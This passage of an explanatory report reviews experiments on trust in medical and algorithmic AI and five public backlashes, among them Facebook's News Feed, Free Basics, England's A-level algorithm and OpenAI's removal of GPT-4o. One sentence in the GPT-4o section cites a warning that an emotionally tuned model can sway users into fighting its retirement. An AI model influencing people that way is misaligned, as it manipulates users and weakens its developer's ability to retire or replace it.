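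Companies are therefore likely to know a lot about what their users do, less about what those users value, and least about people who never use their products. An illustrator who has never opened an image generator does not appear in the company's usage records, although her drawings may be in its training data. She also would not have been invited to an interview open only to users. Her belief that the company doesn't know what matters to her could well be correct, and better records of its customers would not change that.

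## Experiments on what makes people trust a system's designers

A person may correctly believe that an AI company knows nothing about what matters to her, yet distrust the company for another reason. Experiments are the best way to tell whether the belief itself lowers trust, but experiments on technology have mostly varied related factors, such as whether a machine can take into account what is unusual about a patient, who built the machine, or whether anyone listens to the people it is used to assess. Most of these experiments are about medicine.

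### Uniqueness neglect

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports experiments that offered people medical care from either a human or an automated provider. People were less likely to use the automated provider, and they would pay more to switch from a machine to a comparable human than to switch the other way.

The researchers blamed uniqueness neglect, the worry that AI is less able than a person to take account of a patient's own characteristics and circumstances. British respondents expressed much the same worry about loans and benefit claims. To show that this was the reason, and not a general dislike of machines, the researchers measured the worry and then tried to remove it:

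- People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more.
- In a statistical analysis, how much people worried about neglect accounted for their resistance.
- The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised.
- It disappeared when people were judging care for somebody else.
- It disappeared when the AI only advised a human doctor, who made the decision.

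The result about other people's care is the most informative, because someone who simply thinks machines are bad at medicine should not want a neighbour to use one either. The other two ways of removing the worry change more than the attention a patient gets. Care described as "personalised" may also sound more accurate, and a doctor who makes the decision can catch the machine's mistakes and answer for them.

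Researchers disagree about how much this worry matters. In three of the experiments, participants compared two providers of skin cancer screening, emergency triage or pacemaker surgery. One provider was always human. The other was either human or automated, and sometimes had a better record. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) re-examined these results in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*. Whether the second provider was a machine explained 13% to 22% of the variation left over after the other factors (a partial eta squared of 0.13 to 0.22), while the providers' records explained 45% to 48%. When the machine was much better at screening for skin cancer, participants tended to prefer it, with an average rating of 5.97 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference and 7 the strongest preference for the machine.

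Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had never claimed people always refuse AI, only that people count it as a drawback in a provider, much as they would a higher price. They cited an experiment in which participants weighed the type of provider against its accuracy and cost, and type counted slightly more than accuracy. But the options were all between 81% and 87% accurate, so differences in accuracy could have little effect on participants' choices. In a rejoinder, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) called uniqueness neglect a promising explanation of resistance to AI. Their remaining objection was that other researchers might cite the work as if accuracy made no difference.

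### Later tests of the idea

The preference for a human doctor may depend on how much people trust doctors. Lee and Rich (2021), in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, gave 187 Black and White Americans a skin cancer scenario taken from the earlier experiments, in which either an AI or a physician made the decision. A week earlier, the participants had answered questions about how much they mistrusted healthcare's treatment of their ethnic group.

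Participants with low mistrust rated their trust in the AI's decision at 4.98 out of 7, on average, and in the physician's at 5.78. Those with high mistrust, nearly three-quarters of whom were Black, gave ratings of 4.66 and 5.01, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was smaller in the high-mistrust group mainly because they trusted physicians less. They also rated the AI slightly lower than the low-mistrust group did.

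Lee and Rich's study replicates the preference for human doctors among people who trust the medical system, but it does not establish that the preference is weaker among people who don't. The gap in favor of human doctors was 0.80 among those who trust the system and 0.35 among those who don't. Judging by the standard errors that Lee and Rich report, the difference of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.36, so it could be due to chance.

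Some later work supports the same conclusion, though. Frank, Elbæk and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare*, surveyed two representative European samples during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that about one person in ten would have used an AI physician. People's feeling that human physicians neglected what was unique about them helped predict who would use one, but their fear that AI would neglect it did not. The survey cannot show cause, but it is a reminder that a patient who fears AI will overlook her is comparing it with a doctor who might not. A person deciding whether to trust Facebook has no such human alternative to compare it with.

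*Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* (2022) found that patients preferred human doctors even though they knew AI could be as accurate as an expert. They worried about privacy and about whether AI would tailor treatment to their condition.

*Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* (2023) reports that people underestimate how many others share their moral views. They also expect AI to be less accurate about people with rare views, so they expect it to misjudge their own. The more they expect this, the less they accept having AI score their morals. The feeling that a system can't understand "someone like me" may therefore rest partly on overestimating how unusual one is, and people might still feel misunderstood even if a designer understood them exactly.

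People may also react more to the idea of AI than to anything it does. In an experiment described in DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025), 300 people rated medical advice without knowing its source. They found the AI's advice more trustworthy than the doctors', even when the AI was wrong. So the text itself did not seem neglectful to them, and a fluent answer can presumably seem attentive whether or not it is good.

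### Who built the system

Uniqueness neglect is a belief about machines. Testing beliefs about their designers requires varying the designers, as *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) did. The participants were 579 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The researchers told them that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who earned its "Masters" qualification, which gives workers access to better-paid tasks.

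The experiment went as follows:

1. Participants read how the organisation had made the algorithm. Some read that its own computer scientists had built it, some that computer scientists and other staff had built it together, and some that an outside company specialising in assessing applicants had. The researchers also varied how much the organisation published about the algorithm, whether it used machine learning or experts' rules, and whether staff reviewed its decisions.
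2. They saw a table of error rates. In one version these were about 6% for every group. In the other they were very uneven, for instance 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women.
3. They took a quiz on what they had read, and could not go on until every answer was right.
4. They entered their worker ID and received a pass or a fail, which was in fact random.
5. They rated the fairness of the process on six questions, which the researchers combined into a seven-point scale.

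Because participants thought the result was their own, they had more at stake than someone imagining an illness. Those who failed rated the process 1.03 points less fair than those who passed. Uneven error rates lowered the rating by 0.40 points. The design team made almost no difference on average. Compared with the outside company, the in-house computer scientists scored 0.13 points higher and the mixed team 0.20 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Together, the facts about how the algorithm was made explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The team also did not significantly change how people reacted to passing or failing.

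The average hides something, however. When the outside company had built the algorithm, uneven error rates cost it about a point. When either in-house team had built it, they cost almost nothing:

- Outside company: −1.07
- In-house computer scientists: −1.07 + 0.97 = −0.10
- Mixed in-house team: −1.07 + 1.07 = 0.00

When error rates were even, people rated the outside company's algorithm slightly higher than the in-house ones, so the team seems not to matter when the two conditions are averaged. Nobody asked participants to explain their ratings, but Wang and colleagues suggest they assumed that an in-house team had good reasons for uneven rates and that an outside company might not care about the workers' interests. If this guess is right, people used the team's identity as a clue to its motives only when something looked wrong.

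Publishing details of the algorithm also had no significant effect on average, and it made people react more strongly to uneven error rates (by a further 0.49 points). People may hold a company to a higher standard when it publishes its methods.

The experiment is weaker evidence about perceived understanding than it may seem. None of the three teams included any Mechanical Turk workers, so participants never judged an algorithm that people like them had helped to design. Participants had read about the team, since they passed the quiz, but Wang and colleagues suspect that many did not believe the description or did not know what difference a team makes. Fairness is also not quite the same as trust, because a worker can think a test is fair and still not want her income to depend on it.

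### Stated values and training data

Companies often publish principles to show that they care about the people they affect. Lee and Rich tested this approach in interviews with 21 people, 17 of whom had medium or high mistrust of healthcare. Each read four descriptions of the same skin cancer AI. The first was the brief one from the experiment, and the second added figures on its training data and accuracy. The last two also made a promise, one of fairness in general and the other of an effort to eliminate racial, gender and other discrimination.

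All 21 participants found the figures reassuring, and 15 liked the promise about discrimination best. The most mistrustful participants were glad to see that promise but doubted that it was sincere or would work. The vaguer promise of fairness was less popular, and one woman became more worried after reading it because it had not occurred to her that the AI might be unfair. The study was small and every participant saw every version, so it can generate ideas but not measure an effect. Its results suggest that a promise of good values is least convincing to the most mistrustful people, as one would expect if they doubt the motives of whoever is making it.

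Similar values may not be enough to create trust. Chen, Zu and Song (2023), in *Research on the influence and mechanism of human–vehicle moral matching on trust*, studied 200 people's trust in two kinds of self-driving car. A utilitarian car tries to do the most good overall, even if that means sacrificing someone, while a deontological car keeps to fixed duties. Trust was higher when a utilitarian was paired with a deontological car than when person and car matched. Chen and colleagues attribute this to self-interest. A person may approve of sacrificing one life to save five but not want to be in the car that does it. Shared values did raise trust in the London experiment with two advisers, but there the values had no consequences for the students.

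Training data is a more concrete sign of whom the designers had in mind. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that an AI was diagnosing their rash from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits, which differed at random in six ways, and chose the one they preferred in each pair. They also rated how much they would trust each diagnosis, and the ratings closely followed the choices.

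People were 11.9 percentage points more likely to choose a visit when told that the AI had been trained on data representative of the US population than when told nothing about the data. Telling them that the data was disproportionately White, male and wealthy made no significant difference. Perhaps people assume the worst when a company says nothing, in which case admitting the problem does it no further harm. Or perhaps many did not see why such data would be a problem. The experiment also leaves out who collected and labelled the data. A developer could, for example, use photographs of every skin tone but have them all labelled by doctors from one background.

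People's reactions to unequal results also depend on what they think caused the inequality. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) showed 85 people hypothetical cancer-detection models that were more accurate for one race than another. Participants found the gap more acceptable if they thought cancer was harder to detect in one group than if they blamed skewed data collection. People may therefore forgive designers more readily for a poor result they could not avoid than for one caused by their own oversight. However, the researchers recruited mainly through an engineering department, student residences and data-science groups, and people who know less about machine learning might not draw this distinction.

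### Listening to people and measuring them

Designers can take account of individuals by collecting more data about them or by asking them. Robertson, Woods and colleagues tested both in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023). They asked 2,675 American adults to imagine that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea and to choose between a human specialist and an AI clinic. The researchers randomly varied eight details of the story. Overall, 47% chose the AI clinic.

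In one version, the clinic's staff would "carefully listen to understand your lifestyle, preferences, values, and goals" in a 45-minute interview with a trained counsellor. This raised the odds of choosing the AI by a factor of 1.27, enough to move an even split to about 56%. In another, the AI would use 36 measurements of the patient to produce a unique treatment plan. This had no significant effect, although it seems to address uniqueness neglect directly. Longoni and colleagues, by contrast, had found that describing the care as personalised removed people's resistance.

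The interview added 45 minutes with a person to what was otherwise a visit to a machine, and some respondents may have wanted human company more than the chance to explain their values. The results therefore do not settle whether people want someone to hear them and care little about being measured. The patient could explain her values to the counsellor but could not change how the AI worked.

Robertson and colleagues came closer than the other experimenters to comparing the complaint about designers' knowledge with the complaint about their motives. Besides the listening and the measurements, they varied whether the story promised that the AI was free of bias from drugmakers' and insurers' money. Neither that promise nor a promise that the AI was free of racial bias made a significant difference. People may still care about motives, because a promise costs a clinic nothing and someone who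 suspects the clinic of chasing profit has little reason to believe it, whereas the interview sounds like something the clinic would have to pay for.

Robertson and colleagues also found that Black respondents were less likely than White respondents to choose the AI (odds ratio 0.73), while Native American respondents were more likely to (1.37). Neglect by human doctors therefore seems insufficient to explain who chooses AI, since it would be expected to push both groups towards it.

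### How understanding compares with accuracy, results and oversight

Three of the experiments varied both signs of attention to people and other factors that might affect trust. They used different measures, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Experiment | Attention to people | Performance | A favourable result | Oversight and openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (points of fairness out of 7) | Mixed in-house team instead of outside company: +0.20, not significant | Even error rates across groups: +0.40 | +1.03 | Staff review: +0.09; published details: −0.15; neither significant |
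| Robertson and colleagues (share choosing AI, starting from 50%) | Listening: +6; tailoring: not significant | AI more accurate than specialists: +10 | Not varied | Own doctor explains and uses the advice: not significant |
| Bracic and colleagues (percentage points) | Representative data: +11.9 | From worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist: +32.5 | Not varied | Clinician present: +18.4; approval by the US drug regulator: +11.1 |

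In each experiment, attention to people affected trust less than performance did, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment it mattered far less than getting a good result. The ranking is less certain in Robertson and colleagues' experiment, where the margins of error for listening and accuracy overlap a good deal, so the two might matter equally.

In Bracic and colleagues' experiment, the size of the accuracy effect depends on the starting point. Hardly anyone wants an AI that is worse than an ordinary doctor, and moving from there to the level of a general practitioner was worth 19.1 points by itself. Going on from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist added:

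32.5 − 19.1 = 13.4 points

That is about the same as representative data. So people seem to insist on basic competence, and once a system has it, they seem to value a sign that the designers considered the whole population about as much as further accuracy. Representative data may also appeal to people partly because it suggests accuracy, since a patient with dark skin could reasonably take it to mean that the AI will work on her.

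Oversight had mixed results. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), regulatory approval raised people's odds of intending to use an AI device by a factor of 1.73, more than high performance (1.59) or oversight by a health professional (1.47). But only high performance (1.48) and expert endorsement (1.30), not regulatory approval, significantly raised trust in the device's results. People may use a product because a regulator approved it without thinking better of the product, much as Mayer and colleagues would predict.

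Favourable results do not always increase trust either. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* reports five studies in which people were less willing to follow medical AI when it told them nothing was wrong. Unlike a worker who benefits from wrongly passing a test, a patient who is wrongly given the all-clear may die as a result.

### From an imagined clinic to an industry

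These experiments give participants information they would seldom have in real life. Bracic and colleagues note that patients rarely learn how accurate a medical AI is or what data it learned from. Someone deciding whether to ask ChatGPT about her chest pain, for example, has no reliable figure for how often it is right about people like her. Bracic and colleagues also cite evidence that patients, who can't easily judge a doctor's skill, trust doctors who seem empathetic, communicate well and know them. An experiment that tells participants how accurate the AI is removes the need for such clues, so it probably exaggerates the importance of accuracy and understates the importance of seeming to understand people.

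Imaginary choices also have no real consequences for participants. Nobody in Robertson and colleagues' experiment had leukaemia, and a person who did might care much less about a pleasant interview. Wang and colleagues made the stakes seem real by deceiving their participants, but the deception lasted only a few minutes and concerned a minor qualification.

The participants were all people who answer surveys online. Random assignment still makes the comparison between versions fair, because similar people read each one, but the effects may not be as large among people who avoid online panels because they distrust technology. Much of the work was also done before chatbots became common. An American who read about an "AI provider" in 2019 had probably never talked to one, and may have pictured something much cruder than the AI that half the country now uses.

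The biggest leap is inferring trust in an industry from trust in a system. Robertson and colleagues invented their clinic, and Bracic and colleagues did not name the company that had made the AI, so participants may have given little thought to the designers. Attitudes to a product and to its makers can differ a lot, as Morning Consult's polls on ChatGPT and AI companies showed. An offer to listen might therefore improve people's opinion of a clinic but not of Meta. It might even harm Meta's reputation if people who already distrust the company assume that it is listening in order to sell them something. Researchers could test this by making the same offer under the names of a hospital, an unknown start-up and Meta, and asking participants some weeks later how much they trusted each.

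## Five cases of public backlash

People who protest against a real product usually have something at stake and know whom to blame, unlike most participants in these experiments. The product's designers often explain afterwards what they had believed about people.

The five disputes below took place between 2006 and 2026. Four involved technology companies. In the other, a public body designed the system, so that case can be used to test whether people accuse only companies of failing to understand them. In each case the designers assumed something about people, and the protesters' objections help show whether the fault lay in the designers' knowledge or their goals.

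### Facebook's News Feed

Until September 2006, people who wanted to know what a friend was doing on Facebook had to visit that friend's profile. On 5 September the company introduced News Feed, which put a constantly updated list of friends' activity on every user's homepage. A companion feature, Mini-Feed, listed each user's activity on their own profile.

The designers assumed that nobody would mind Facebook delivering information people could already look up. InternetNews' *Facebook Fixes Feed Problem* points out that the feeds showed friends only what they could have found themselves, and that Facebook's employees were frustrated to hear this called a privacy problem. Mark Zuckerberg titled his first reply "Calm down. Breathe. We hear you" and told users that the company had not removed any privacy options.

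He was right about the options, but it was the effort of checking each page that had given people some privacy. A student who removed her relationship status after a break-up had in principle told all her friends, but only those who visited her page would notice, perhaps weeks later. News Feed could show the change to all of them the same afternoon. The designers had removed the effort without realising that anyone depended on it. The users' complaint, which was mainly that Facebook did not understand them, was therefore fair.

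Fortune (2016) reports the designers' memories of the protest. Chris Cox recalled that the team woke up to find a group of more than a million members called "I Hate the News Feed, Turn It Off". Ruchi Sanghvi said that about 10% of users threatened to delete their accounts or boycott the site. Both were looking back a decade later, and the group may have taken longer than one night to reach a million members. Bloggers counted nearly 100,000 members in another protest group less than a day after the launch.

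Three days after the launch, Facebook (2006) announced new settings that let users stop the feeds from showing when they commented on a photo, added a friend, removed their relationship status or left a group. Zuckerberg said this gave them control "just as they requested". The announcement did not mention a way to turn News Feed off, which the largest group had requested.

Facebook kept News Feed because its data showed that people were using the site more despite the protest, according to Silicon Republic's *How old do you feel now that Facebook's News Feed is 10*. Looking back in 2016, Zuckerberg said "we didn't know what we were doing" and that this inexperience had probably helped, because the team might not have gone ahead if it had known what was coming.

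Some of the protesters were probably wrong about what they wanted, and came to like the feed once they got used to it. But the new settings may also have dealt with the worst of the problem. Some of the extra activity could have been the protest itself, since people had to use Facebook to join a Facebook group. And a student whose friends were all on the site could not easily leave, however she felt about the company.

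### Free Basics in India

Nearly a decade later, Facebook faced a dispute in India over a service for people who were not yet online. Internet.org, later renamed Free Basics, launched there in February 2015. It let people with a mobile phone but no data plan use Facebook and a few other websites for free, with phone companies bearing the cost. The version an Indian adviser saw had 36 bookmarked sites plus Facebook, the only social network on offer, according to *Inside story of Facebook's biggest setback*, a *Guardian* article reprinted by Gulf News.

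Zuckerberg (2015), in the *Times of India* article *Free Basics protects net neutrality*, wrote that the people the service was for were offline because they could not afford the internet or did not know what it could do for them. He believed a free sample would solve both problems, and reported that half of those who first came online through Free Basics were paying for the full internet within 30 days. He compared the service to a public library, which does a lot of good without holding every book, and asked, "Who could possibly be against this?"

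One opponent was Osama Manzar, whose foundation taught villagers to use computers. Manzar admired Facebook and had answered its employees' questions about India for months without pay. He turned against the project when he saw that it would make Facebook the gatekeeper to the web for hundreds of millions of people who had never seen the rest of the web. Consulting someone who knew the affected population well did not prevent the dispute, because he objected to Facebook's control over the service.

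Nikhil Pahwa, who edited a telecommunications news site, argued that Free Basics broke net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favour some websites over others. A job site on the free platform would have a large advantage over a rival that Facebook left out. In April 2015 Pahwa and a group of volunteers launched a website that helped people write to the regulator, and more than a million did so within two weeks. Vijay Shekhar Sharma, who ran the payments company Paytm, told Zuckerberg that his offer was like the British coming to help India collect its taxes and naming the percentage they would take.

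These were complaints about motives and power. Zuckerberg replied that Free Basics had nothing to do with Facebook's commercial interests, and noted that its version of Facebook carried no advertisements. But a Facebook executive told the *Guardian* that the company expected more than 30% of the new customers it hoped to add worldwide by 2020 to come from India. The critics had good reason to be suspicious, because a service without advertisements can still recruit people who will see them later.

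Facebook also failed to understand its opponents. According to one employee, its senior leaders in India could only think to "address myths" and "educate" policymakers. This approach followed the deficit model, and it failed because critics like Pahwa already understood the service well. In December 2015, when the regulator was asking for comments on net neutrality, Facebook showed every Indian user a message with a button for sending the regulator a template letter in support of Free Basics. By the company's count, 16 million people sent one, but the template did not answer the regulator's questions. The Hindu quotes the regulator's letter of 18 January 2016, which accused Facebook of turning a consultation into "a crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll".

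On 8 February 2016 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) banned phone companies from charging different prices for different online content, with a fine of 50,000 rupees a day for violations. TRAI reasoned in its *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* that because most Indians were not yet online, whoever chose the free websites would shape what newcomers knew of the internet. It also doubted Zuckerberg's account of how people would move on to the paid internet, asking how they would pay for the rest if they were offline because they could not afford it.

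Zuckerberg's figure of 50%, if accurate, would partly answer that question. But Facebook had refused to release the details behind an earlier figure of 40%, so its critics could not check. TRAI did allow phone companies to give away a limited amount of data that people could use on any website, and it later considered other ways for people to get free access.

People without internet access had almost no part in this argument. Zuckerberg spoke for them by citing a farmer called Ganesh, who had used Free Basics to look up the weather and crop prices. The protesters, who wrote emails and watched online videos, already had access. Some people without it might well have preferred 36 websites to none, so the protest's success does not show that the people Free Basics was meant for opposed it.

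When the *Guardian* asked the executive why Facebook had fought for so long, he said that every change the company made caused protests, after which it would adjust the change slightly and "people get used to it". He guessed that Zuckerberg had expected the same in India. If he was right, Facebook had learned from disputes like the one over News Feed that users come to accept changes, and wrongly assumed that a regulator with the power to refuse them would too.

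### England's A-level algorithm

A-levels are the exams that decide which university most English 18-year-olds can go to. In March 2020 the government cancelled them because of Covid-19. It directed Ofqual, the exam regulator, to have grades calculated instead, and to keep the overall results close to those of other years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method:

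1. Teachers estimated the grade each student would most likely have got in each subject, and ranked the students in order.
2. A statistical model predicted how many of each grade every school should get in each subject. It used the school's past results, adjusted for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams.
3. The teachers' ranking determined which students' grades went up or down to fit the prediction.
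4. Where a school had very few students in a subject, the model relied more on the teachers' estimates, because no model can predict results reliably for a handful of people.

Ofqual had a good reason not to use the teachers' estimates alone. Those estimates would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted what a student would achieve on a good day, and some teachers were more generous than others.

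Students received their grades on 13 August. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) shows that 39.1% of the 718,276 grades were lower than the teachers' estimates and 2.2% were higher. Of the 274,566 students, 177,196 (65%) had at least one grade lowered and none raised.

The designers had assumed that people would accept a method that was fair on average. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, illustrated the mistake when he gave evidence to MPs, in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). Imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. All of them can reasonably think of themselves as A students, but in a normal year some would do badly on the day:

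1,000 × (1 − 0.8) = 200

An exam normally shows which students those 200 are. Ofqual had to choose them without one, so it gave a B to students who had not had the chance to sit the exam. Taylor told the committee that the fundamental mistake was to think this "would ever be acceptable to the public".

Ofqual had consulted the public about its method. Taylor, in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, notes that 89% of respondents agreed with the method's aims and that all the teaching unions supported it. He concludes that people readily believe a policy is fair overall but quickly change their minds when it affects them. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) faults the regulators for asking the public mostly about the process for calculating grades and not about its effect on individuals.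 A parent might agree that national standards should stay the same and still be furious that her son lost his place to study medicine because of earlier pupils' results at his school.

This was mainly a complaint about what the system did not know. British survey respondents made much the same complaint about loans and welfare benefits, saying that a system would overlook whatever was unusual about their own case. Ofqual knew in advance that this would happen to some bright students at schools with a history of poor results. It estimated that about 0.2% of grades would be wrong for this reason, but it could not tell which ones and relied on appeals to correct them.

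Many people also thought the algorithm favoured private schools, which tend to have smaller classes. Taylor replied that it had reduced their advantage. Ofqual's figures partly support both views. The table shows the percentage of grades that were A or A* at private schools and at sixth-form colleges, which are large state institutions for students aged 16 to 18.

| | Private schools | Sixth-form colleges | Gap |
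|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 exams | 43.3% | 21.9% | 21.4 points |
| Algorithm, 2020 | 48.7% | 22.0% | 26.7 points |
| Final grades, 2020 | 60.4% | 31.5% | 28.9 points |

The algorithm widened the gap compared with 2019, as its critics said. The final grades that the protesters won, nearly all of which were teachers' estimates, widened it more, though no student had to accept a lower grade than a teacher had predicted.

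The government and Ofqual gave way on 17 August and let every student keep whichever grade was higher. UCAS, the university admissions service, received higher grades for 160,000 students (UCAS, 2020). About 15,000 of them had lost their first-choice place and now met its conditions. The following January, the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would avoid useful statistical models for fear of another backlash.

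Taylor argues that a better algorithm would not have made much difference. He had an interest in blaming the task instead of how Ofqual carried it out, and the committee's chair summed up his evidence as "Not me, guv". But his view has some support, since Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models and none won public confidence. The four nations were not independent tests, though, because the Scottish protests came first and showed students elsewhere that protest could work.

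Ofqual knew more than Taylor's confession suggests. It had advised the government to hold socially distanced exams, and Taylor said it had warned from the start that calculated grades would struggle to win public support. Ministers went ahead with calculated grades anyway. The case shows that a public body with no profit motive can still be accused of not understanding people.

### The removal of GPT-4o

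On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to its predecessor, GPT-4o. The company presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model and seems to have assumed that users with a better model would not miss the old one.

Some users missed GPT-4o badly. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work, including 6% that did both. One user who ran a creative business called the model a partner and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Most of the posts (59%) fitted none of Lai's categories, so these figures are a better guide to what the protesters who gave reasons cared about than to how common each reason was.

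Users also resented having no choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai argues that this lack of choice turned private disappointment into a collective protest about rights. Comments in Japanese were similar. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a user who had cried all morning, called the old model a friend and asked to be able to choose it again.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. It later came close to admitting that it had not understood how people used the model, writing that after bringing it back, it "learned more about how people actually use it day to day" (OpenAI, 2026). Some subscribers had told the company they needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI said it used this feedback to improve the personality of two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and to let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic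 ChatGPT is.

OpenAI had records of how people used GPT-4o, but it seems to have underestimated what the model meant to some of them. The protesters' complaint that the company didn't understand its users was therefore largely fair.

The dispute also damaged opinion of the company, at least among the protesters. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of posts from the movement by theme. Experiences with GPT-4o accounted for 8,548 posts. Together with posts about OpenAI's response and whether users trusted it, the total was 17,335, which leaves:

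17,335 − 8,548 = 8,787

The protesters wrote about OpenAI's conduct slightly more often than about their experiences with the model. One post in Lai's collection blamed the company's greed. But people who join a campaign are likely to be angrier than other users, and the posts came from only 381 accounts.

A company might also understand what people want and have good reasons not to provide it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them so much that they fight to prevent its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. The study also tested the complaint that later models had lost their empathy, and rejected it. If that is right, users were mistaken about what had changed, though they may well have preferred the old model.

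On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had promised "plenty of notice". Business and education customers could keep using the model in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

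OpenAI justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company estimated that about 10% of the world's adults, more than 500 million people, had used ChatGPT by 2025. If most of them were still using it, 0.1% would be roughly half a million people. If the figure counts free users, who had never regained access to GPT-4o, it also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it. Most people had evidently switched to other models, but this does not show that the rest were wrong to object.

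### AI data centres

Data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI models, need a lot of electricity, and many use water for cooling. They affect people who may never have used a chatbot, and those who live next to one can't avoid it by giving up AI products.

In Tucson, Arizona, the developer Beale Infrastructure wanted the city to annex 290 acres of desert for a complex called Project Blue, so that the city could supply it with water. Supporters emphasised jobs and tax revenue, and the developer offered to use reclaimed water. But residents were more concerned about the strain on the desert city's water and power supplies, and about officials' secret negotiations, and they filled public meetings to object. On 6 August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against the annexation. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits with an air-cooled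 design, which addressed much of the objection about water but not the concerns about electricity.

Microsoft gave up more readily in Caledonia, Wisconsin, where it dropped a planned data centre in October 2025, citing community feedback. In January 2026 the company promised to pay enough for electricity to keep its data centres from raising other customers' bills, and said it would not ask for local property tax cuts.

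Microsoft's promises suggest that it saw the problem as one of cost. The developers may have misjudged how much residents would object, but knowing them better would not have removed the conflict, because a company can know how much a family worries about its electricity bill and still need the power. The residents' complaint is closer to one about motives than one about understanding, although they can object to paying for a company's growth without thinking the company wicked. They may want a share of the benefits or a say in what happens to their town.

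Lai's study of GPT-4o draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means staying and trying to change things. Some ChatGPT users threatened to switch to Google's Gemini, but most people who live near a data centre would have to move house to exit. They rely instead on voice, which they can use at the city council. Some may also be using planning disputes to object to AI in general, because planning applications are among the few matters involving AI on which their local representatives vote.

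### What decided the outcome

The same charge, that designers had not thought about the people affected, fits very different disputes.

| Case | What designers assumed | What people objected to | Main complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Feed | Friends' visible activity was fit to broadcast | Exposure | Knowledge | New settings; the feed stayed |
| Free Basics | Some free internet was better than none | Facebook's control over access | Motive | The regulator banned it |
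| A-level algorithm | People would accept fairness on average | Losing a grade without sitting an exam | Knowledge | The government reversed it |
| GPT-4o | A more capable model would replace the old one | Loss of a companion, a tool and a choice | Knowledge | Restored for paying users, then retired |
| Data centres | Jobs and tax revenue would win support | Water, electricity and secrecy | Motive, or simply cost | Some refused, moved or withdrawn |

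In the disputes over News Feed, A-levels and GPT-4o, protesters corrected a real misunderstanding of people. But Facebook and OpenAI each made a concession and later got most of what they had wanted. Facebook kept News Feed, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Protesters did better where somebody outside the company could refuse, as TRAI and Tucson's council did, or where the decision belonged to a government that had to face voters. The outcome seems to have depended less on whether the designers had misunderstood people than on who had the power to stop them.

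The disputes also help explain why asking people in advance so often fails. Facebook questioned Manzar about India and then showed him a finished product. Ofqual asked whether people agreed with its aims. Neither asked people about the actual consequences they would have to live with. Ofqual could have shown a sample of students the grades the model would have given them and asked whether they would accept the result. It would probably have discovered the problem in June rather than August.

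### Why backlashes are a biased sample

These cases show that misjudging people can lead to a backlash, but not how often it does, because each case attracted attention through its backlash. Products that misjudged people just as badly but upset nobody are not included.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that companies make 1,000 changes to their products, and that 400 of the changes rest on a mistaken belief about users. Eight of those 400 cause a backlash, as do two of the other 600. Someone who studies the ten backlashes will find a misjudgement behind 80% of them:

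8 ÷ 10 = 80%

But hardly any of the misjudgements caused a backlash:

8 ÷ 400 = 2%

Now suppose that only ten of the 1,000 changes rested on a mistaken belief, and the same eight caused a backlash. The ten backlashes would look the same as before, but 80% of misjudgements would now lead to one. We cannot tell these two situations apart by studying only the backlashes. The Facebook executive's remark that people protest at every change and then get used to it is one person's impression, but if it is right, famous disputes may be a small part of the total.

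Hindsight adds a further bias. A company surprised by a backlash has almost by definition misjudged something, if only how angry people would be, so anyone who looks for a mistaken assumption afterwards will find one. It is also more comfortable for designers to admit that they didn't realise how much something meant to people than that they knew and went ahead, so their explanations probably make ignorance look more common than it was.

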